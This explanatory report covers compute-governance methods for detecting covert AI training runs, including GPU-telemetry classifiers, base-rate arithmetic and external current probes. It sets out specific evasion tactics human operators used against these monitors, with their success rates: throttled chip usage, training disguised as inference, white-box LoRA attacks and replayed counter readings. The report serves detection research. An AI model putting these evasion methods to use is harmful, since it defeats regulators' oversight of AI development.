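# Detecting covert AI training and hidden AI computing among similar legitimate activity

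## Why hidden AI training and hidden data centres are hard to pick out

Covert AI training is the secret training of an artificial-intelligence model in breach of a duty to register the training or a limit on it. Detecting it is a topic in compute governance, the branch of AI policy concerned with regulating AI through computing hardware. During training, chips adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions, write code or label images. Both run on the same specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, and in the same kind of data centre.

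Many proposals in compute governance work only if someone can tell training from inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), an experimental study, notes that they mostly assume this ability. It cites, for example, a proposed international agreement that would monitor, restrict or prohibit large training runs while leaving inference unrestricted. A verifier, the party that checks compliance, would have to find a rare forbidden job among many lawful ones.

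Verifiers face two problems. In the first, the chips are on record but their use is uncertain. For example, a data centre whose owner says it serves a chatbot may be training a new model at night. In the second, nobody has declared the chips, and the verifier must first find the building that holds them. Meter readings, billing records and inspectors can help with known chips. For undeclared chips, the verifier has only signs detectable from outside the site, such as heat, electricity demand, construction work and deliveries.

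The difficulty of detecting hidden AI work depends as much on who is hiding it as on what they hide. A customer who uses rented cloud chips has to hide the work from the cloud provider. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that the provider should act as an intermediary for the regulator, much as banks already do against money laundering. The provider knows which hardware the customer rented and for how long, because it bills for both, and the customer can hardly falsify that record. It also logs power draw and network traffic for maintenance, and some providers log how busy each chip is. However, cloud services are normally designed so that the provider can't see the customer's code and data.

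A data-centre owner that trains its own models is harder to check because it controls the building, the meters and the telemetry (readings from the chips themselves). A regulator must either trust the owner's records or bring its own instruments. Such owners are common. Heim and colleagues point out that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest computing companies or in partnership with them. A state can hide even more, because it can keep a facility off public registers, withhold grid data and refuse visitors. The verifier is then usually another state, which works from satellite images, trade records and intelligence.

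### What "unregistered" means in law

Laws on large models set their thresholds in operations, meaning single additions or multiplications. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations to the US government. Heim and colleagues estimated that such a run would need around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, running at 34% of their peak speed. (The H100's nominal peak in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which gives a figure closer to 40,000 chips on the same assumptions.) President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending the reporting requirement.

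The European Union has a lower threshold, in force since August 2025. Under Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the computation used in training passing 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires "large frontier developers" to register. The New York State Senate's bill text defines these as developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of over $500 million in the preceding year. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the operations total. The state opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en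 72 horas* (2026), and large developers must register by January 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

The registration section of the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a developer's names, offices, main owners and three contact persons, but not a list of training runs. The supervising office may, however, ask for further information in the form it prescribes. A developer that fails to file risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. If a large developer withholds a required document or makes certain misleading statements, the state's attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These sums are small compared with the cost of the computing. Renting 60,000 chips at even one dollar per chip-hour costs $1.44 million a day.

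The act has gaps that matter to a verifier. It covers only individuals, companies and other nongovernmental bodies, so a state project falls outside it. A developer with revenue under $500 million does not have to register, however large its training run, though it must still publish basic information about a model on release and report serious incidents. The act also may not survive in its present form. A presidential order directs US federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider burdensome, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, names the New York and California laws as likely targets.

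The EU's reporting duty applies to models and New York's to companies, so neither keeps a register of individual training runs. In both places, developers report on themselves. Experiments on detecting covert training are mostly designed for possible stricter rules, under which a run would need permission or be banned.

### What a chip does in training and in inference

A neural network consists of layers, and each layer mainly performs a matrix multiplication. The layer multiplies a table of numbers X from the previous layer by its own table of parameters W to get Y = XW. Training repeats a three-stage cycle built around this multiplication.

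1. **Forward pass.** The chip sends a batch of examples through all the layers, from first to last, and keeps the intermediate results in memory. At the end it compares the model's prediction with the right answer and expresses the error as a single number, the loss.
2. **Backward pass.** The chip works from the last layer back to the first and calculates how the loss would change if each parameter changed a little. Each layer receives a table G, which holds the sensitivity of the loss to that layer's output. From it the chip computes XᵀG, the gradient for the layer's own parameters, and GWᵀ, which it passes to the layer before. (The raised T means that rows and columns change places.)
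3. **Parameter update.** A procedure known as the optimizer shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, W becomes W − ηXᵀG, where η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Adam, a widely used optimizer, also keeps two running averages for every parameter and refreshes them each time.

When many chips share a training run, they usually exchange gradients over the network before each update so that they all continue from the same parameters. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

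Inference needs only the forward pass. In a language model, inference has two phases. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which keeps its multiplication units busy. It then generates the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token it must read the parameters from memory again, which leaves the multiplication units waiting part of the time. Operators process many users' requests together to reduce this waiting.

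Training and inference use similar arithmetic, so counting multiplications or measuring how heavily a chip is used does little to distinguish them. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, because it contains two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. A third of the arithmetic in training is therefore the same computation that inference performs, and the rest consists of multiplications of the same kind and size.

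The remaining differences between training and inference are mostly in the optimizer update and the rhythm of the training cycle. The update involves little arithmetic but a lot of reading and writing to memory, since the chip must access every parameter and its running averages. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp measured the electric power of a single chip and found that the update made training particularly recognisable. Training also needs memory for intermediate results and running averages that inference can do without, and it changes the parameters, which inference does not. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists monitoring such changes in memory as a possible test and estimates that it would take up to three years to develop. The same report expresses scepticism about a test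 that looks simpler, checking the numerical precision of the chip's calculations. That test relies on training using higher precision than inference, but at least one company has trained a large model in an 8-bit format.

These differences may also shrink. In reinforcement learning, now a common form of training, the model produces many attempts at a task, and the chips then adjust its parameters according to how well the attempts did. Producing the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation, because their patterns on the chip may converge and because developers can now make models more capable by using more computation during inference.

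### Look-alikes on a chip and on a map

A look-alike is a lawful activity that produces nearly the same measurable signs as the activity a verifier is looking for. The signs that the verifier relies on as evidence are called a signature. Heim and colleagues expected the signature of a leading training run in 2024 to be tens of thousands of chips in fairly constant use, regular patterns of communication between machines, and little traffic with the outside world.

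Large-batch inference looks most like training. An operator that summarises millions of documents, or generates text for later use, has no users waiting for replies, so it can group the inputs, fill the chips and run them evenly for days with little outside traffic. Scientific computing resembles training in other ways. A simulation of the weather or of a molecule may occupy many linked chips for weeks, and those chips exchange results at regular intervals, much as chips exchange gradients during training. Cryptocurrency mining also produces constant load and heat, although its calculations have little in common with a neural network's and its chips hardly need to communicate. Heim and colleagues think a provider can probably use such observable properties to separate AI work from graphics and science. It is harder to tell one kind of AI work from another.

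Most of this detail can't be seen from outside a building. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the 40,000 to 60,000 chips of a 10²⁶-operation run need about 28 to 42 megawatts, not counting cooling. Many industrial sites draw about as much. An ordinary data centre for storage and websites has the same windowless halls, transformers, cooling units and backup generators as one full of AI chips. Factories also draw steady power around the clock and give off heat. Hospitals have generators and large cooling plants, and they can resemble a small training cluster, though they use far less electricity than a leading one. Training and inference fleets use power differently, but a verifier can use that difference only after identifying the site as an AI data centre.

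### Accidental and deliberate masking

Lawful facilities can hide a covert cluster without their operators knowing, as when the cluster is in an industrial district among similar-looking sites. A verifier can prepare for this accidental masking by collecting readings from many lawful sites and learning how much they vary.

An operator, meaning whoever runs the chips, may deliberately disguise forbidden work by altering it to resemble something lawful, mixing it with lawful work, or placing it where similar lawful activity is common. It may also divide a job into parts too small to attract attention. Heim and colleagues compare this last tactic to "structuring" in finance, where criminals break up a large payment to stay below the amount that a bank must report. A verifier can learn little from measurements of lawful activity about how far such an operator will go, because the operator can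 adapt to whatever detector it expects to face. However, Heim and colleagues expect that a customer who reshapes a workload to escape monitoring will probably lose performance, which makes the run slower or more expensive.

Workload classification, the sorting of computing jobs by type, was an unsolved problem even for jobs that no one was trying to disguise. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists as an open question whether jobs can be reliably sorted into training, inference and work unrelated to AI, for example from the way a processor is used. Other open questions are whether providers could do this with the high-level data they already collect, to preserve customers' privacy, and whether a method could keep up as chips, software and algorithms change. The paper treats resistance to deliberate evasion as a separate challenge, since customers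 might add noise to their use of the hardware or spread a job over several accounts, providers or clusters.

Some earlier results looked better than this list suggests. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a public collection of more than 3,000 GPU jobs, distinguished AI workloads across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy. They caution that researchers in this area had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware configurations and with more uniform software and data than real customers would use. They add that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given the consequences when a provider wrongly reports a customer to a regulator.

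### Detection rates, false alarms and rarity

Four quantities show why a 5% error rate can be too high. The detection rate is the share of real violations that a monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of lawful cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of examined cases that are real violations. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations, and an inspector can use it to estimate how likely a flag is to justify a visit.

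Researchers can measure the first two on test data. Precision also depends on the base rate, through Bayes' rule. With d for the detection rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate:

precision = (d × b) / (d × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose that a verifier examines 1,000 sites, of which one is a violator, with a monitor that has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The expected numbers are these:

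| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violator | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Lawful sites | 19.98 | 979.02 | 999 |
| All sites | 20.93 | 979.07 | 1,000 |

The monitor flags about 20 lawful sites for one true violator, so its precision is about 4.5% (0.95 / 20.93). It is still useful because it raises the chance that a flagged site is the violator from 0.1% to about 4.5%, and leaves the verifier with about 21 sites to inspect instead of 1,000. But a verifier who treated every flag as proof would accuse about 20 innocent operators.

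Raising the detection rate to 100% would increase precision only to 4.8%, because the false alarms would remain. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% would nearly double precision. For a flag to have an even chance of being right, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one lawful site in 1,000. Accuracy, the share of all cases that a monitor classifies correctly, is a poor guide because a monitor that never flagged anything would classify 999 of the 1,000 sites correctly and find no violators.

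Masking raises the false-alarm rate when lawful work resembles training, and the false flags fall mostly on the operators who do that work. It also lowers the detection rate when violators disguise their activity. If disguise cut detection in the example from 95% to 50%, precision would fall to 2.4% and the violator would have an even chance of escaping notice. The verifier could respond with a more sensitive threshold, but that would cause more false alarms. Across a large fleet of chips, even a very low false-alarm rate can produce more flags than inspectors can follow up.

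### Signatures and compute accounting

Detection by signature starts from a measurable pattern and asks whether it looks like the forbidden activity. Compute accounting starts from a facility's total capacity and checks that declared and verified work explains all of it. Whatever remains calls for an explanation, whether or not it looks like training. (Heim and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for estimating how much computation a customer has consumed.)

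A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the operator can account for 6.5 million of them, 700,000 remain. Chips may have been idle for some of those hours, which a power meter can help to confirm because idle chips draw much less power. At a third of peak speed, the missing hours would allow a little under 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the EU's notification threshold. A verifier could accept that gap for one month, but if it appeared every month for a year, it would add up to roughly the whole threshold.

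With accounting, the verifier does not have to recognise every disguise, but does need trustworthy evidence about the declared work. Otherwise, an operator could record a training run as inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* discusses FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), a proposed family of chip mechanisms that might use such accounting to show that a chip did not perform certain operations. FlexHEG is still at an early stage of design.

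Accounting also requires a complete list of the chips. It can reveal unexplained chip hours in a known facility, but not in an undeclared building, where the verifier doesn't know how many chips there are. Comparing the number of chips a manufacturer sold with the number that owners have registered may show that some are missing, but not where they are. To find them, the verifier has to rely again on signatures, which some legitimate sites share.

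## Detecting disguised training from a GPU's own counters

Compute accounting needs trustworthy evidence about what known chips are doing, and the easiest source is telemetry, the chips' own readings. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, by Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia, tests whether these readings can reveal disguised training. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented disguises and then retrained a classifier to catch them.

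### Earlier classifiers

GPU readings reveal a lot about what a chip is doing, at least when nobody is hiding it. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses labelled jobs from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which includes seven readings for each GPU. The task is to identify which of 26 neural-network designs was running from one minute of readings. The best classifier in the paper was right 93.02% of the time, using only 28 numbers per minute that described how much each reading varied and how each pair of readings varied together. The same method was right only 81.80% of the time on the first minute of a job, possibly because loading and preparing data looks much the same for every network.

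All 3,430 jobs were training jobs, and none was disguised, so the challenge did not test whether a classifier can tell training from inference. It is still relevant to privacy, because five of the nine readings Rahman and Tajdari use are among the seven that Tang and colleagues used to identify the type of network. Rahman and Tajdari describe their method as privacy-preserving because the readings contain no code, data or model parameters, but a monitor with access to those readings may still learn something about a customer's model that the customer would prefer to keep secret.

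A more intrusive method is *Wave* (2026), by sept-usc, the name of the GitHub account that hosts its code. It uses Nvidia's profiling software to measure the individual calculations within a program and check whether a model running inference is at least, or at most, as large as its operator claims. Rahman and Tajdari report that it identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy but adds 1,200–5,300% to running time. A one-minute job would therefore take between 13 and 54 minutes, which rules out continuous monitoring. For this reason, Rahman and Tajdari used only readings that the chip produces anyway.

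### Nine counters and 1,404 runs

The classifier uses nine counters, read once a second. They show how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, the clock speeds of the processor and the memory, and the data flowing to and from the host computer.

Rahman and Tajdari collected these readings from nine Nvidia GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a large data-centre chip. Each run used one to eight GPUs in a single machine.

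| Kind of work | Distinct workloads | Runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training | 93 | 867 |
| Inference | 40 | 352 |
| Other | 16 | 185 |
| Total | 149 | 1,404 |

Of the 867 training runs, 421 were disguised. The rest ranged from small image classifiers to language models with 70 billion parameters. Most of the inference runs used language models, and the "other" group included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. All the runs together took about 117 GPU-hours, an average of five GPU-minutes each.

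### Why a fixed threshold fails

A simple monitor might use one number that is high in training and low in inference. The obvious candidate is arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. A chip has to read a model's parameters from memory before it can compute with them, so the intensity is much higher when it uses each parameter for thousands of tokens at once than when it uses it for a single token.

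The matrix multiplication Y = XW shows how this works. Suppose that W has d rows and d columns, that X holds B tokens, and that each number takes up two bytes. The multiplication needs about 2Bd² operations. The chip moves 2d² bytes for W, 2Bd for X and 2Bd for Y, which gives:

arithmetic intensity = 2Bd² / (2d² + 4Bd) = Bd / (d + 2B)

For d = 4,096, the intensity is about 1 operation per byte with a single token and about 670 with 1,000 tokens. Each second, an H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations and move about 3.35 × 10¹² bytes, so it needs around 300 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units fully occupied. Memory bandwidth limits its speed below that level, and arithmetic limits it above. Engineers call this the roofline model because a graph of attainable speed against intensity slopes upward and then goes flat.

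Training has a high intensity because it handles large batches, while generating an answer for one user has a very low intensity. But the formula doesn't depend on whether the chip later changes W, so inference with enough tokens or images in a batch also has a high intensity.

Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 configurations that involved no training on a data-centre version of the H100, and 101 of them (35.3%) fell within the range of arithmetic intensity they had measured for training. Image recognition entered the range as batch size increased. When language models processed prompts in 32-bit arithmetic, their intensity matched that of training almost exactly, while token-by-token generation stayed well below it. A threshold low enough to catch the training runs would also have flagged much ordinary inference. Rahman and Tajdari deliberately chose difficult cases, so the 35.3% does not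 estimate how much real inference resembles training.

### How the classifier works

Because the level of activity is ambiguous, the classifier also uses how activity changes over time. Rahman and Tajdari cut the readings into overlapping windows, most often 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 features for each. Of these, 117 are standard statistics, made up of 13 measures, such as the average, maximum and spread, for each of the nine counters. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a counter's readings resemble its readings from 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 seconds earlier. The rest describe patterns such as regular cycles in power, growth in memory use and time spent idle.

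Reading a GPU's counters once a second can't resolve a cycle shorter than two seconds, and a training step on a small model often takes less time than that. The forward pass, backward pass and parameter update then blur together in the readings. Slower patterns are still visible, including pauses to load data, test the model or save a copy of it.

The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, in this case 400. Each tree sorts a window by a series of yes-or-no tests on the window's features, such as whether memory use is growing. The trees differ because each learns from a different random sample of the data. Their combined vote gives a probability that the window shows training. A regulator could flag windows at a lower probability than a cloud provider that wants to avoid falsely accusing its customers.

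The version meant for use classifies work in two stages. The first forest separates machine learning from all other work. It uses every feature, including absolute levels, because machine learning usually fills a lot of memory and keeps the chip busy. The second forest separates training from inference without absolute levels, so it receives no average, minimum or maximum for power, memory or clock speed.

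There are two reasons to leave out levels such as power draw. First, the same level can mean different things on different chips and for different models. A draw of 350 watts is close to the limit of some desktop cards but only half the limit of an H100, so a classifier that relied on such numbers might just memorise the hardware and models in its training data. Second, levels are easy to manipulate. An operator can slow a chip until it draws only as much power as one serving a chatbot, but it is harder to remove every trace of the training rhythm.

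### Accuracy across the whole test set

The classifier labelled 98.21% of the 30-second windows correctly. It flagged 98.90% of the training windows and 3.06% of the others, which would produce many false alarms in a large fleet. Accuracy was almost as high with shorter windows, at 98.15% for five seconds. An ordinary linear method reached only 89.81%, which suggests that much of the information lies in combinations of features.

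These figures include at least 413 disguised runs, although Rahman and Tajdari present them as the result for undisguised work. The figures come from 1,396 runs, and only 983 of the study's 1,404 runs were undisguised. A better figure for undisguised work is 97.6%, the average accuracy when a classifier trained on ordinary jobs labeled a workload that was missing from its training data.

The classifier worked well on unfamiliar GPU models when it had learned from a variety of others. Trained on eight models and tested on the ninth, it was 99.80% accurate on the B200 and 100% accurate on each of the others. Training on a single GPU model worked much less well, and classifiers trained on one consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips. A regulator would therefore need readings from a variety of hardware, but perhaps not from every new chip before monitoring it.

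### Five rounds between monitor and evader

In each round, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises to exploit weaknesses in the current classifier, measured how many it missed, and then added examples of those disguises to its training data. By the end they had 20 families of disguise, some with several variants. In the fifth round they gave the evader full knowledge of the classifier (a white-box attack).

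They also retrained the classifier without each family in turn, then tested it on the family left out. This held-out-strategy test measures whether the classifier can recognise a disguise it wasn't trained on. The ranges below run from the worst family or variant to the best.

| Round | Class of disguise | Detection rate before retraining | Detection rate after retraining | Detection rate with the family held out |
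|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | Manipulated chip usage | 6–96% | 100% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory use and imitation of other work | 20–95% | 100% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training presented as inference | 48–57% | 100% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of disguises | 83–100% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Training presented as inference across several chips | 71–100% | 100% | 99.6–100% |
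| 5 | White-box attacks | 6–100% | 100% | 43–87% |

New disguises often worked at first. The original classifier, trained only on ordinary jobs, caught one family of disguises in the first round 6% of the time and never caught one family in the second. Retraining always restored the detection rate to 100%, even for the white-box attacks, some of which had evaded the previous classifier 94% of the time.

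Retraining could produce the 100% figures only because the readings still contained some trace of training under every disguise. The figures don't show how well a monitor would detect a new method that an evader keeps secret, because the monitor would have no examples of it to learn from.

### Disguises missing from the training data

The held-out results come closer to that situation. The average detection rate was 95.2% across the 18 families that did not involve white-box attacks, and 92.2% with the two white-box families included. Five families fell below 90%: two kinds of manipulated chip usage (59.1% and 80.4%), one mixture of training and inference (87.3%), and the two white-box families (87.4% and 42.6%).

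The averages give each family equal weight, as if evaders chose at random, but a real evader would look for the method most likely to work. If the evader found the family that the classifier detects least often, the detection rate would be 42.6%. Even an evader with no inside knowledge could have used another family, which the classifier caught 59.1% of the time. That family evades detection by keeping the chip lightly loaded, so the training takes longer.

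The averages should also be treated with caution because Rahman and Tajdari held out one family at a time, while related families stayed in the training data. When they held out one of the multi-GPU disguises, for instance, the classifier still learned from the other three. An entirely new class of disguise would be harder to recognise. The detection rates before retraining are a better guide to that case, since they measure how well each round's classifier detected methods designed to beat it. They ranged from 48% to 57% in the third round and from 71% to 100% in the fourth, so the classifier seemed to be getting better at detecting new methods. The white-box attacks then brought the lowest rate down to 6%.

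The family with a 42.6% detection rate combined white-box knowledge with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that keeps a finished model's parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Instead of changing the whole d × d table W, LoRA learns two narrow tables, of sizes d × r and r × d, whose product is added to W. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, it trains 131,072 numbers, 0.8% of the 16.8 million in W. The optimizer therefore has little to update and keep in memory, so the most recognisable part of training almost vanishes. In this family, the evader also mixed the training with a large amount of inference.

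This weakness matters less for a limit on very large training runs, which is aimed mainly at developers building a new model from scratch, because LoRA is of little use for that. It would matter more for a rule against modifying an existing model, such as a ban on removing its safeguards.

Detection was most reliable on machines with several GPUs, where all four families had held-out rates of at least 99.6%. Rahman and Tajdari say this is because the classifier learned to recognise the traffic between chips, which follows a different pattern in training than in inference. The nine counters cover traffic between a GPU and its host computer but not traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs. If the classifier used the NVLink pattern, it must have picked it up indirectly, for example from changes in power while the chips waited for one another.

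This is encouraging, because any run large enough to reach a legal threshold needs many chips. But the four families were all multi-GPU versions of disguises from the third round. They did not include the white-box attacks, which were the most successful on single GPUs.

Every new disguise requires retraining the detector, so some researchers are looking for detectors that don't need a list of known disguises. For example, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* studies power readings from a single GPU using a one-class method, in which a detector learns the pattern of one kind of work and rejects whatever fits it badly.

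### The argument from energy

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the monitor an advantage, because the backward pass makes training use about three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens. An evader can shift that energy use to another time or do less training, but can't train without using the energy. They expect energy to become a more important clue as evaders learn to fake the others.

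The difficulty is that a power meter measures watts, or joules per second, and does not count tokens. The two are related as follows:

power = energy per token × tokens per second

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and inference about two. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy per token, but if it handles a third as many tokens per second, it draws the same power. For example, a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at 700 watts could run a model with 7 billion parameters at about 29,000 tokens a second in inference or train it at about 9,500, and would draw 700 watts either way.

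| | Operations per token | Tokens per second | Power | Energy per token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inference | 1.4 × 10¹⁰ | 28,600 | 700 W | 0.0245 J |
| Training | 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 9,500 | 700 W | 0.0735 J |

Inference often draws less power than this in practice, because chips wait for memory or for users. Rahman and Tajdari cite a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud that found lower power use in inference than in training. That study reflects ordinary customers' use, and an operator with a long queue of documents to process could keep its chips much busier. The roofline results suggest this is possible, since many kinds of inference used the chip about as intensively as training did, but they measure arithmetic intensity rather than power, so they don't prove it.

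The factor of three is not constant either, because it includes only arithmetic. A chip that generates text for a single user reads all 7 billion parameters, or 14 billion bytes, for every token. At the H100's memory speed, it can produce at most about 240 tokens a second. Even if it drew only 300 watts, each token would take about 1.25 joules, some 17 times the training figure in the table. With LoRA, training takes roughly twice as much arithmetic per token as inference instead of three times, because the chip doesn't compute gradients for the fixed parameters, which removes about half of the backward pass.

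The classifier's success doesn't support the energy argument either. The forest that separates training from inference receives no absolute power levels, and Rahman and Tajdari describe it as relying on the shape and rhythm of the readings. They did add a measure of cumulative energy in the third round, but over a fixed-length window that is just average power multiplied by time.

The argument is much stronger if the verifier knows how many tokens the chip has processed. Suppose the operator in the example says its chip is running inference and can prove that it processes 9,500 tokens a second. Inference at that rate would account for only a third of the 700 watts, and the operator would have to explain the rest. This is compute accounting with energy in place of chip-hours. It works only if the verifier knows the model's size, has a token count that the operator can't inflate, and can tell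 how many of the tokens were in prompts and how many were generated one by one. If the verifier can predict the energy use of lawful work only to within 10%, an operator could hide training that uses up to 10% of the energy, equivalent to 6,000 chips in a fleet of 60,000.

A site's total energy use can also rule out a large training run, even without a token count. On chips like the one in the example, 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and 49 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A site that used 10 gigawatt-hours in total could not have completed such a run on those chips, however it arranged the work.

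Disguising training also makes it more expensive. If training occupies only a quarter of the chips' time, the run needs four times as many chips or four times as long. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that disguises of this kind make no economic sense for the largest models, although they don't work out the cost. The cost could be far lower than the full cost of the extra chips if the company would run the extra inference anyway for paying customers.

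### Limits of the tests

No experiment in the study used more than eight GPUs, whereas a run of 10²⁶ operations would need tens of thousands. Large runs link many machines over a network, and Rahman and Tajdari did not test how network traffic affects the readings. They think training will remain distinctive at that scale because the chips must communicate so much. That seems plausible, but an operator with thousands of chips also has more ways to divide the work among them.

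The runs were very short. Some of the features that Rahman and Tajdari added in the fifth round depend on how memory use changes in the first 30 seconds of a job. A monitor would record the start of a months-long run only once, and would miss it if recording began later.

The test covered a narrow set of lawful work, with 40 inference workloads and 16 others. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that it left out data processing, predictive analytics and inference for many users at once. Commercial AI data centres routinely serve many users at once, and this is probably the most important look-alike. Because the test omitted much of the work most common in real monitoring, the false-alarm rate in use could be higher or lower than the reported 3.06%.

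All the chips were Nvidia models released since 2020. Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also make AI chips, and a classifier for those would need equivalent readings and new training data. Rahman and Tajdari built the disguises with PyTorch, a standard programming framework, and did not test attacks that rewrite the low-level code controlling individual calculations on the chip.

The method also assumes that the GPU's counters are accurate. Rahman and Tajdari checked the power counter by connecting a desktop computer to a metered wall socket during 49 workloads. For ordinary work, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for every extra watt that the GPU reported, so the readings were fairly accurate when nobody interfered with them. The rest of the computer, which the GPU's counters don't cover, drew 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work but 180–230 watts under four of the disguises,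 because they kept the main processor busy. A verifier with both sets of readings could have noticed the extra power use.

A cloud customer who controls only its own programs should not be able to alter the counters. But Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that someone with full control of the host computer, such as the hardware's owner, can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, and that even the H100 has no built-in tamper-proof log. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold for such an owner only if new hardware protects the readings at the source, signs them on their way to the verifier, and prevents anyone from replacing the monitoring software with a more lenient version.

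Monfared and colleagues tried to avoid relying on trusted counters. The verifier sends the chip a calculation of known difficulty and times the answer. A late answer suggests the chip is busy with something else. This method indicates whether a chip is in use but not what it is doing, and the heavier calculations use considerable power themselves. Monfared and colleagues offer the results as rough indicators rather than proof. Gargiulo and Kulp were concerned that an operator could forge the chip's readings or replay old ones, so they measured the electric current from outside instead.

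## Detecting disguised training with an external power probe

An owner who can falsify a GPU's counters can record them during a lawful inference job and replay the recording while the chip trains a model, so the training itself needs no disguise. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that retraining a classifier can't solve this problem, because the readings it receives look like those of lawful work.

In *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, a proposal on the research fundraising site Manifund, Rahman traces the weakness to flaws in Nvidia's software and in any operating system running alongside the AI work. He plans to add sensors that measure the machine from outside, including a current probe, a thermal camera, microphones and magnetic sensors.

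### Making a chip's own readings trustworthy

The alternative is to protect the counters with the hardware safeguards Rahman and Tajdari call for. The monitoring program would take its readings from a part of the GPU's firmware (the chip's built-in software) that the owner can't alter, and the chip would sign the readings with a secret key built into the hardware.

A signature alone would not stop the owner from replaying an old reading, because the old signature would still be valid. The verifier would therefore send the chip a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip would have to include it in the signed reply. An old recording would contain the wrong nonce, so the verifier could detect it. The machine would also have to check at start-up that the monitoring program is the approved version. Otherwise the owner could install a classifier that labels everything as inference.

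Nvidia's recent data-centre chips already have some of the necessary parts. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) examines the security of Nvidia's confidential computing, a feature meant to keep a customer's work secret from the owner of the machine. Each GPU has a secret key fused into it and uses that key and measurements of its firmware to produce a signed report. A verifier can learn from this report that the chip is genuine and which firmware and driver it uses. But *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload*, a forum post about Rahman and Tajdari's study, notes that the protection does not yet extend to telemetry and that nothing currently makes chip manufacturers build the missing parts.

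Even a complete system might not withstand a data centre's owner, who has the chips and plenty of time to attack them physically. Monfared and colleagues cite low-cost attacks that have broken Nvidia's confidential computing, and note that Nvidia does not claim to protect against advanced physical attacks.

### What the probe measures

To measure the current from outside, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a Rogowski coil, a flexible loop of wound wire, around the cables that supply power to an Nvidia H200 NVL, a card version of the H100's successor. When the current in a cable changes, its magnetic field changes too and induces a voltage in the coil:

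voltage = M × dI/dt

Here I is the current, and M is a constant that depends on the coil. The instrument adds up this voltage over time to recover the fluctuations in the current. A steady current induces no voltage, so the probe can't measure the chip's average power use. The probe's specified range begins at 34 Hz (cycles per second). A verifier would also need an ordinary power meter to compare energy use with declared work.

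The probe's advantage is speed. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the current about 10 million times a second for five seconds, which gives roughly 50 million readings of a single quantity. Rahman and Tajdari's nine counters, read once a second, would give 45 readings in the same time.

Patterns slower than 34 Hz still appear in the recordings, because the fluctuations change in strength as the chip moves between phases of work. Gargiulo and Kulp tracked these changes with what they call the envelope, the strength of the current calculated over successive two-millisecond frames. Their classifier is a two-stage random forest, like the one in the counter study. It uses 30 features, of which 22 describe how the signal's power is spread across frequencies and eight describe the envelope. None depends on the absolute strength of the signal.

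### Why the parameter update stands out

Almost all of the signal's power was below 20 kHz. Higher frequencies accounted for about 0.4% of the power during inference, the forward pass and the backward pass, and about 1.5% during the parameter update. The phases of training differed most clearly below 200 Hz, in patterns that last five milliseconds or longer.

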